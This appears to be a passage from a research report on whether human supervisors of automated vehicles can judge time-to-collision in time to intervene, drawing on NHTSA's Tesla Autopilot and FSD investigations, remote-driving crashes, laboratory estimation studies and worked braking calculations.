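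The video from the forward cameras could easily have misled investigators about whether anyone could have reacted in time, because the pedestrian becomes visible in it only about 2 seconds before impact. When police returned at the same hour and drove the same vehicle slowly towards an officer in similar dark clothes, the driver saw her from 194 metres away. This is an upper limit, because the driver knew what to look for. The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the vehicle's tablet, but the tablet's log showed no such activity and the streaming company's records contradicted her account of the phone.

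### Visible hazards in the Autopilot investigation

In investigation EA22002, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes from 2018 to August 2023 in which Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, was allegedly on. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. These 211 collisions killed 14 people.

For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard (NHTSA, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024).

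| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

The hazard was thus visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, more than half. NHTSA also established what the driver did in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. In 78%, the driver did not steer or steered less than a second before impact. Together, these figures imply that in at least 60% of the incidents the driver neither braked nor steered until less than a second before impact, if at all.

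A driver may see a hazard before being able to tell that it is one. At 30 m/s, a stopped car that comes into view 10 seconds ahead is 300 metres away, but with the usual looming threshold its image does not visibly grow until 4.5 seconds before contact. The time a hazard is visible therefore overstates the time in which a driver could see the danger. The 4.5 seconds would still be enough, because at that speed a driver who needs 1.0 second to respond and 2.0 seconds for hard braking has to start responding 3.0 seconds before contact.

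In the same example, a driver who plans to start responding at the last safe moment but overestimates the time left by 1.0 second will press the brake with 1.0 second left. A timing error would explain later braking only if it were more than a second, or larger still if the driver had planned a safety margin. Errors at a steady speed in the laboratory were mostly much smaller, so it is more likely that most drivers in these crashes were not looking, did not recognise the hazard or expected the car to deal with it. NHTSA concluded that they were not sufficiently engaged in driving.

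Timing errors are most likely to have mattered in the 42 crashes where the hazard was visible for 2 to 5 seconds, because a half-second delay could decide the outcome. NHTSA did not publish the drivers' responses separately for this group, so the published data do not show whether they braked hard but slightly too late.

NHTSA opened the investigation because of a smaller set of crashes, in which Teslas hit emergency vehicles and roadworks vehicles on motorways. In an earlier document on 16 such crashes, NHTSA found that the scene would have been visible for an average of 8 seconds, where video existed. Data for 11 of the collisions showed that no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact, too late for the driver to do anything useful. These crashes belong to the same investigation,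 so they do not independently confirm the findings from the larger set.

Other Autopilot crashes had little to do with judging when the car would reach a hazard. In 55 of the 446 crashes that NHTSA studied most closely, the driver seems to have accidentally switched off the automatic steering by nudging the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of these, the crash came less than five seconds later. These drivers had to notice that the car had stopped steering itself. In another 53 crashes, the car lost traction on a wet or slippery road and usually left its lane almost at once.

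The crashes in NHTSA's files are also an unrepresentative sample. Tesla receives data mostly from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18% of the crashes that police reported in 2021 involved an airbag. The files therefore probably miss many small timing errors. Suppose a driver travelling at 15 m/s brakes hard, but 0.1 seconds too late to stop before hitting a stationary car. The impact speed is about 4.7 m/s (11 mph), which may not set off an airbag. A driver who never brakes hits the car at 15 m/s and is much more likely to appear in the data.

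Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 to add stronger controls on driver attention, and NHTSA closed the investigation because of that recall. NHTSA had linked foreseeable misuse by drivers to at least 13 fatal crashes.

### Time to respond under Full Self-Driving

NHTSA has since investigated Tesla's more capable system, supervised Full Self-Driving (FSD). One investigation, begun in October 2024, concerns sun glare, dust and other conditions that reduce the cameras' visibility. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software either did not detect that its view had deteriorated or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which the software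 had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla has been developing an update that helps the software detect when its cameras can't see well. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects that it has not heard of every crash, because limits in Tesla's internal data prevented a uniform search.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded this investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The analysis focuses on whether the software can detect reduced visibility and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026). Like the German law on Level 3 driving, this description does not specify how many seconds are sufficient.

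Software may be able to detect that the sun is blinding its cameras long before any car is in the way, so an alert about poor visibility could in principle come much earlier than an alert about a hazard. An alert that comes only when a crash is imminent loses this advantage. The driver may also be dazzled. If glare hides a stopped car until it is 60 metres away, a driver travelling at 30 m/s has 2.0 seconds left, and hard braking would take up all of that time.

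A second investigation, PE25012, concerns cars that drove through red lights or on the wrong side of the road with FSD on. When NHTSA opened the investigation, it listed 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. The other 44 ended without a crash, but the totals do not show in how many of these the driver prevented one and in how many the road was clear.

When an automated car runs a red light, the driver may have very little time to react. If a car stopped at a red light wrongly sets off at 2 m/s² towards a lane of crossing traffic 5 metres ahead, it reaches the lane after 2.2 seconds. One second after it starts, it is moving at 2 m/s with 4 metres to go, so a driver who ignores the acceleration would expect another 2.0 seconds when only 1.2 remain. The driver also has to realise that the car did not set off because the light changed.

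EA26002 was still active in July 2026, when NHTSA demanded more data from Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Both investigations still appeared to be open in early December 2026, and neither seemed to have led to a recall.

On October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, but they had not independently confirmed that it was on. If his account is right, the supervisor did not judge when the hazard would be reached, as in the Tempe crash.

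### Three crashes under remote control

NHTSA's crash data also include three crashes in which a remote employee was driving a Tesla robotaxi. The first happened in July 2025 at 8 mph and the second in January 2026 at 9 mph, both just below the 10 mph limit that Tesla gives for its remote staff. The third happened in Houston in 2026.

These crashes are more relevant to how well people judge distance through a camera. The employees were steering and braking, so they had not failed to notice an automation error. At 9 mph (4.0 m/s), hard braking takes up only 0.3 seconds. If the driver needs 1.0 second to respond and the video link adds 0.4 seconds in total (an assumed figure close to Motional's), the braking decision has to come at least 1.7 seconds, or about 7 metres, before the obstacle. A remote driver who mistakes 6 metres for 8 will wrongly think there is still room to stop.

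Misjudged distance is only one possible cause. The driver may have overlooked the obstacle, misjudged the width of the vehicle or steered badly because of the delay. It is also impossible to calculate a crash rate from the three crashes, and compare it with the rate for drivers in the vehicle, without knowing how many miles remote staff drove.

### How quickly safety operators disengage the automation

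Companies that test automated vehicles log the moments when a safety operator takes over, which may be the most direct measure of how quickly supervisors act. On the Tempe trip, for example, the software alerted the operator that it was disengaging about 19 minutes before the crash, and she took control 3 seconds later. She re-engaged it 10 seconds after that.

Average response times can make supervisors look quicker than they are, because the slowest responses may end in crashes and be left out of the data. Suppose operators' response times average 2.0 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and every hazard leaves 2.5 seconds to respond. About a quarter of the responses will come too late, and the average for successful takeovers alone will be about 1.7 seconds.

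Recorded takeover times also depend on the mix of situations. Many takeovers are precautions made with plenty of time to spare, and people tend to act later when they have more time, as in the experiment by Mole and colleagues. A fleet that meets few emergencies may therefore record slow takeovers. Company instructions also affect timing. Uber expected its operators to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was imminent, which discourages acting early enough to leave a margin for error. Uber also asked operators to mark each takeover on a tablet as either "Critical" or "Autonomy", meaning odd but harmless behaviour, so it could have analysed the two kinds separately.

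An operator who takes over quickly may still crash. Uber's records from September 2016 to March 2018 list 37 other crashes and incidents involving vehicles in automated mode. In one, the operator took over, steered away from an oncoming car and hit a parked one. In 25 of the 37, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. Needless braking makes such collisions more likely, but the records don't show how many of the test vehicles had braked needlessly.

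Measured takeover time depends most of all on the event from which it is measured. In the Tempe crash, the operator's steering disengaged the software 0.18 seconds after the alert, about 1 second after she looked up and 5.6 seconds after the radar first detected the pedestrian. Measured from the alert, this takeover would rank as far quicker than the 3-second takeover earlier in the trip.

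## Whether laboratory findings carry over to real monitoring

Participants in the laboratory experiments estimated arrival times on request, in trials lasting a few seconds, mostly using a screen or headset. Supervisors watch for hours, and nobody asks them for an estimate. Applying the errors measured in the laboratory to supervisors assumes that people judge a real approach much as they judge a simulated one, and that they judge hazards while monitoring much as they do when asked to. Researchers have tested the first assumption fairly well but have barely tested the second.

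### Estimates in real vehicles

In *Forward Collision Warning Requirements Project Tasks 2 and 3a Final Report*, Kiefer, Cassar and colleagues (2005) describe a test-track experiment with 51 drivers aged 20 to 70. Each driver set the cruise control to 30, 45 or 60 mph and approached a mock car, closing the gap at 10 to 30 mph. When 3.6 or 5.6 seconds remained before a collision, special glasses turned opaque, and the driver pressed a button at the moment they thought the cars would have collided. Meanwhile, the vehicle towing the mock car swerved out of the lane, and an experimenter in the passenger seat took over the steering and brakes.

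Drivers generally pressed much too early. In the report's charts, their average estimates ranged from 0.40 to 0.70 of the true time, so they would have judged 3.6 seconds to be 1.4 to 2.5 seconds. Estimates were shorter when the driver's own car was moving faster, but longer when the gap was closing faster.

Both effects could arise if drivers estimate the time left by dividing the gap partly by their own speed instead of the closing speed. A car doing 60 mph that closes on another at 10 mph, with 5.6 seconds left, is only 25 metres behind it. At 60 mph it would cover those 25 metres in 0.9 seconds, so a driver who estimated this way would press far too early. When the car ahead is stopped, the two speeds are the same, so there would be no such error. Kiefer and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, people would press less early for a stopped car than their results suggest,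 because only one of the 12 combinations of speeds included a stopped car.

*Estimation of Arrival Time in Vehicle and Video* (Recarte, Conchillo and Nunes, 2005) compared judgements made in a moving car with judgements made from film, using only stationary targets. Forty people in their twenties sat in the front passenger seat of a car travelling at 60 to 120 km/h and judged when it would pass between two pieces of cloth. Glasses blocked their view for the last 75 to 150 metres. The mean signed error was −1.21 seconds, about 25% of the average true time of 4.8 seconds. When the same people judged film shot from the passenger seat, the error was −0.90 seconds (19%). The difference between the two averages could be due to chance, but individual estimates varied more with the film.

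Feldstein (2024), in *Design and Validation Techniques for Highly Immersive Simulator Systems*, combined 11 other studies with realistic scenes, most of them on film or in simulators, and found that people's estimates similarly averaged about 75% of the true time. In studies with abstract shapes on plain backgrounds, the averages ranged from 50% to 200%. The 75% figure is rough because his analysis ignored differences in design and in the number of participants. The headset users tested by Wessels and colleagues were also more accurate than this. Still, people in real vehicles also tend to underestimate the time left in a steady approach when several seconds remain.

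An early button press is weak evidence that a supervisor would brake early. Participants who press early may be leaving a safety margin, or pressing when they would act rather than when the cars would collide, and a supervisor with either habit would intervene in time. But Recarte and colleagues point out that people watching the film were in no danger and pressed early to much the same extent.

### Errors that change with the display

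In laboratory studies, people tend to overestimate arrival times more, or underestimate them less, when objects move faster. This mostly holds in real vehicles too. Recarte's participants underestimated the time left by a mean of 1.27 seconds at 60 km/h, but by only 0.88 seconds at 120 km/h. Kiefer and colleagues found that drivers were more likely to overestimate the time left when the gap was closing faster, and when the drivers were older.

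Cavallo and Laurent's 1988 test-track experiment is the exception. According to Feldstein, passengers with a normal view made about equally accurate estimates at 30 and 90 km/h, and speed affected accuracy only when they used one eye or had a restricted field of view. A remote supervisor sees a flat, often narrow picture, so the speed error is probably more of a problem in a control room than in the driver's seat.

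The size-arrival effect may also depend on the display. Feldstein notes that the experiments that found it used flat pictures. When other researchers moved real, glowing balls towards participants in the dark, the participants expected larger balls to arrive sooner if they used one eye, but not if they used both. The balls were within two metres, where using both eyes helps most, so this result may not apply to a motorcycle 45 metres away, but Cavallo and Laurent found some benefit from using both eyes at up to about 75 metres. Size may therefore mislead a safety operator less than someone looking at a screen.

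The largest laboratory error, ignoring acceleration, remains untested in these experiments, because Kiefer's and Recarte's vehicles all approached at a steady speed.

People's decisions may differ more between real and simulated roads than their estimates do. Feldstein and Dyszak had 30 people stand at the edge of a campus road while a car approached, and step back when they felt it was no longer safe to cross. The participants also did this in a headset showing a copy of the road. The distances in the table are the average times multiplied by the car's speed.

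| Car's speed | Time left, real road | Time left, headset | Distance, real road | Distance, headset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 2.83 s | 2.32 s | 24 m | 19 m |
| 35 km/h | 2.80 s | 2.02 s | 27 m | 20 m |
| 40 km/h | 2.80 s | 1.87 s | 31 m | 21 m |

On the real road, people stepped back at the same time before the car would reach them, whatever its speed, but in the headset they stepped back when the car was about 20 metres away, however fast it was going. They may have relied on distance because the headset made speed hard to judge, or waited longer because no car could hit them. Both explanations could apply to a remote supervisor, who also watches the road on a display and is in no danger.

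Feldstein also reanalysed data from an older crossing simulator. Its developers had considered it valid, partly because people who left more time to spare on a real road also tended to do so in the simulator. Yet the 72 adults in his analysis chose gaps averaging 9.7 seconds between simulated cars, compared with 14.7 seconds between real ones. The comparison is not exact, because traffic was denser on the real road and people could not change their walking speed in the simulator. But it shows that a simulator can be used to identify correctly who leaves more time, yet give a very inaccurate measure of how much time they leave.

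### How the job differs from the task

Laboratory participants know that they are about to make an estimate. In Wessels and Oberfeld's study, they started each trial by pressing a button. This preparation matters less than one might expect once people are looking at the right object. Kiefer's drivers gave similar estimates after seeing the car ahead for one second and for about ten, and doing sums aloud did not generally make their estimates longer. *Time-to-collision judgments under realistic driving conditions* (2006), a journal article on the same experiment, concludes that a brief glimpse is enough for an estimate, but these drivers knew that they would have to make one.

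In another part of the project, drivers did not know that the car ahead was about to brake. The experimenter distracted them just beforehand, for example by asking them to dial a phone number. An employee in the passenger seat had to intervene in 13.2% of these trials without a collision warning and 6.8% of those with one. Whenever the employee had to intervene despite a warning, the driver was looking down at the phone when it came, and so failed before they could make any estimate.

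In most experiments, the hazard is also certain or nearly certain. Kiefer and colleagues reduced this certainty in a third test by including trials in which the driver was not closing on the car ahead and was supposed to do nothing. A panel on the bonnet blocked the driver's view of that car, then suddenly cleared. When it cleared at about the moment a distracted driver would look up after a warning, the 48 drivers braked successfully without help in over 85% of trials. People can evidently decide quickly even when some cases are harmless. On an ordinary shift, however, the automation will deal with almost every stopped car, and a supervisor may go weeks without meeting one that it won't.

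Time on the job is harder to reproduce in an experiment. Kiefer's drivers made 48 estimates in a one-hour session, so they had no chance to get used to an uneventful drive. The 40-minute vigilance experiments tested longer periods of watching, but not whether they make estimates of arrival time less accurate.

Experience and training might improve estimates. In *The estimation of time-to-collision as a function of visual stimulation*, Cavallo, Laya and Laurent had experienced drivers and beginners ride as passengers on a real circuit and judge when they would hit a stationary obstacle. The experienced drivers tended to use time and distance information, while the beginners tended to use speed and distance. In the 1988 experiment, a narrow view clearly made beginners less accurate, but its effect on experienced drivers fell just short of statistical significance. Experience may help people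 cope with a camera's limited view, but none of these experiments tested trained safety operators. The feedback training by Wessels and colleagues failed to teach people to take acceleration into account.

Employers could test applicants with film, but the results would be only a rough guide to how well they judge from inside a vehicle. Recarte and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 between people's average errors on film and in a car. At that correlation, people whose errors on film were one standard deviation above the mean would average only about half a standard deviation above it in the car. For a remote job, a film test is closer to the work and might predict performance better.

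### A remote intervention, worked through

In prediction-motion tasks, the object disappears before it arrives. Feldstein describes an experiment in which people were more accurate when a simulated car drove behind a bush than when it simply vanished. A supervisor, however, can usually keep looking and correct a bad estimate, which can make a large difference.

Suppose a vehicle travels at 15 m/s towards a hazard 90 metres ahead, which it will reach in 6.0 seconds. It can brake at 6 m/s², so the manoeuvre time M is 15 / (2 × 6), or 1.25 seconds, and braking must start within 4.75 seconds. A remote supervisor needs 1.5 seconds to respond, and the video link adds 0.3 seconds in total. The supervisor must therefore decide within 2.95 seconds, while the hazard still appears at least 3.05 seconds away on the video.

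Now suppose the supervisor overestimates the time left by 20%, judging the 6.0 seconds to be 7.2, and never corrects the estimate. The supervisor plans to decide with 3.05 seconds left, so they decide after 7.2 − 3.05 = 4.15 seconds. Braking starts 1.8 seconds later, when the vehicle is 0.75 metres from the hazard. The vehicle hits the hazard at 14.7 m/s, almost its full speed.

A second look helps even if the supervisor still overestimates the time left by 20%. With 4.0 seconds left, the new estimate is 4.8 seconds, which is 0.8 seconds too long instead of 1.2. If the supervisor watches continuously, they decide when their estimate falls to 3.05 seconds, which leaves 2.54 seconds of true time (3.05 / 1.2).

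| How the supervisor watches | True time left at decision | Distance left when braking starts | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look, with 6.0 s left | 1.85 s | 0.75 m | 14.7 m/s |
| Another look, with 4.0 s left | 2.25 s | 6.75 m | 12.0 m/s |
| Continuously, still 20% wrong | 2.54 s | 11.1 m | 9.6 m/s |
| Continuously, correct estimate | 3.05 s | 18.75 m | 0 |

In general, if the estimate is too long by a fraction p and the supervisor makes it only once, with T₀ seconds left, the decision comes pT₀ seconds late. If the supervisor watches continuously, it comes

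p(R + D + M) / (1 + p)

seconds late. Here that is 0.51 seconds, however early the supervisor first saw the hazard. A supervisor who watches continuously can therefore avoid the collision with a safety margin of 0.61 seconds on the estimated time, compared with 1.2 seconds for someone who looks once.

The supervisor's error should also shrink as the hazard gets closer, if the supervisor made it because the growth of the hazard's image was hard to see. If the hazard is a stopped car, its image grows about four times as fast with 3.05 seconds left as it did with 6.0 seconds left, when the growth was barely noticeable. An error that had fallen to 5% by then would delay the decision by only 0.15 seconds. The vehicle would still hit the hazard at 5.1 m/s, because this supervisor has allowed no margin.

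Kiefer and colleagues also think drivers probably keep updating their estimates and so make up for some overestimates. But continued watching does not remove every error, since speed still influenced estimates in *Time-to-Collision Estimation in a Simulated Driving Task* when the film ran to the end. A supervisor who makes the same proportional error throughout gains only as much from updating as the table shows. A supervisor who divides attention among several vehicles may not get a second look at the hazard.

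### Waiting for the automation to brake

A supervisor who keeps watching faces another problem when the automation may act first. Suppose the vehicle in this example normally starts to brake with 3.5 seconds left. It is then 52.5 metres from the hazard and can stop in time by braking gently, at 2.1 m/s². The supervisor must decide by the time 3.05 seconds remain, which leaves 0.45 seconds to notice that the vehicle has not begun to brake.

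A supervisor watching a screen probably can't tell within 0.45 seconds whether the vehicle is braking. In that time, normal braking would reduce the speed by only about 1 m/s, or 6%, and shorten the distance travelled by about 20 centimetres. If people notice slowing only after the speed has changed by 15 to 25%, as they do with acceleration, the supervisor would need 1.05 to 1.75 seconds to notice normal braking. A supervisor who waited that long before concluding that the vehicle was not braking would decide 0.6 to 1.3 seconds too late.

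A safety operator in the vehicle is better off than a remote supervisor because no transmission delay cuts into the 0.75 seconds available, and the operator can feel the brakes come on. An indicator that lights up as soon as the brakes are applied could give a remote supervisor similar help. But the supervisor would then have to notice when the light failed to come on, which requires knowing when to expect it.

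The vehicle could also start braking earlier, but earlier braking is gentler, so its effect takes longer to see. The vehicle would have to start braking about 4.4 seconds before the hazard to give a remote supervisor time to notice a 15% change in speed. If the supervisor needs a 25% change, it would have to start 6.1 seconds before the hazard, when it is still more than 90 metres away.

These figures assume that the automation always starts braking at the same point. If it sometimes waits until 3.0 seconds remain, which would still allow a comfortable stop, the supervisor's deadline for intervening passes before the automation brakes. The supervisor must then either interrupt some stops that would have gone well or accept that some interventions will come too late.

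### Whether supervisors need to judge time

One could object that supervisors need only recognise danger and stop the vehicle, without estimating when it will reach the hazard. In the example above, a supervisor who acts as soon as the hazard appears, with 6.0 seconds left, stops the vehicle about 44 metres short of it. A 20% error in the estimated time makes no difference, because the supervisor does not use the estimate.

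The objection holds for crashes in which the supervisor never sees the hazard, such as the one in Tempe. It also holds when any apparent danger justifies an immediate stop. For example, a company testing an unreliable vehicle at low speed might sensibly tell its safety operators to stop whenever they see possible danger.

Reacting to every hazard works much less well when the automation usually responds correctly. If the software deals correctly with 999 out of 1,000 stopped cars, a supervisor who reacts to all of them interrupts 999 good stops to prevent one crash. Most supervisors would therefore have to wait to see whether the automation acts, and deciding how long to wait requires judging how much time is left. In the example, a supervisor who overestimates the time left by 20% thinks 3.5 seconds remain when only 2.9 do. By the time this supervisor starts checking whether the vehicle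 has begun to brake, the last safe moment to intervene has passed.

A supervisor could avoid estimating time by acting at a fixed distance. At 15 m/s, the supervisor must decide by about 46 metres from the hazard to stop safely. At 20 m/s the distance is 69 metres, because the vehicle covers more ground during the response and takes longer to stop. A supervisor who waited until 46 metres at 20 m/s would hit the hazard at 16.8 m/s. People in Feldstein's headset experiment seemed to behave much like this, since they stepped back at nearly the same distance at all three speeds. A distance rule works only if the supervisor adjusts it for speed, which amounts to judging time indirectly.

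People may also act at roughly the right moment without consciously estimating when they will reach a hazard, as in the models of braking based on accumulated looming. Supervisors may therefore not need an explicit estimate, but they still have to act in time, which in these models depends on when the looming reaches their limit.

It is less certain how well button presses in a laboratory measure that ability. Wessels and colleagues cite evidence that people's arrival-time estimates are systematically related to when they cross a road, and that people who overestimate how long faster vehicles will take to arrive make riskier crossings. Earlier work in Kiefer's project suggested that drivers decide when to brake hard based largely on the inverse of the time to contact. Both findings make the laboratory errors relevant to supervisors. But Feldstein cites an experiment indicating that people's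 spoken crossing decisions may differ from what they do when they cross, so an estimate made on request is an imperfect guide to action.

### Direct evidence from long monitoring

A direct test would be to interrupt supervisors during a long session and ask them when and where the vehicle would meet a particular hazard. This was not done in the supervision experiments discussed here, and it is uncertain whether anyone has done it.

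Recent work still measures responses rather than judgements of time. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a simulated silent failure steered the vehicle towards a motorcyclist. The researchers recorded participants' response times and the shortest time to contact between the vehicle and the motorcyclist. They also planned to compare behavioural measures with participants' ratings of their experience. The shortest time to contact indicates how dangerous the situation became, but not whether the participant misjudged the time or responded slowly.

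Researchers have paid even less attention to where the vehicle and hazard will meet. Recarte's participants judged when the car would reach targets whose position they already knew. Lu and colleagues asked viewers to mark where other cars were at the end of a clip, but not where their own car would meet one of them.

Practical difficulties may explain some of this gap. Measuring one person's variable error to within about 16% takes around 20 estimates. If hazards are kept rare, at one every 40 minutes, collecting those estimates takes more than 13 hours of monitoring per person. Researchers could instead take one estimate from each of many people, but that would mix each person's scatter with differences between people. Surprise events are also hard to stage. In Kiefer's work with a stationary car, the researchers discarded 10 of 16 trials because drivers reacted so quickly that they seemed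 not to be responding to the warning.

Researchers could test much of this without staging a dangerous failure. During an ordinary session, the screen could go blank while the vehicle approached a car that the automation was about to handle correctly. The supervisor would mark on a map where the vehicle would reach the car if the vehicle did not brake, and press a button at the moment they thought it would get there. Repeating this in the first and last hours of a shift would show whether long monitoring changes the signed error. The questions would still alert supervisors to the purpose of the test, so researchers would also need a group whose first question came after several hours.
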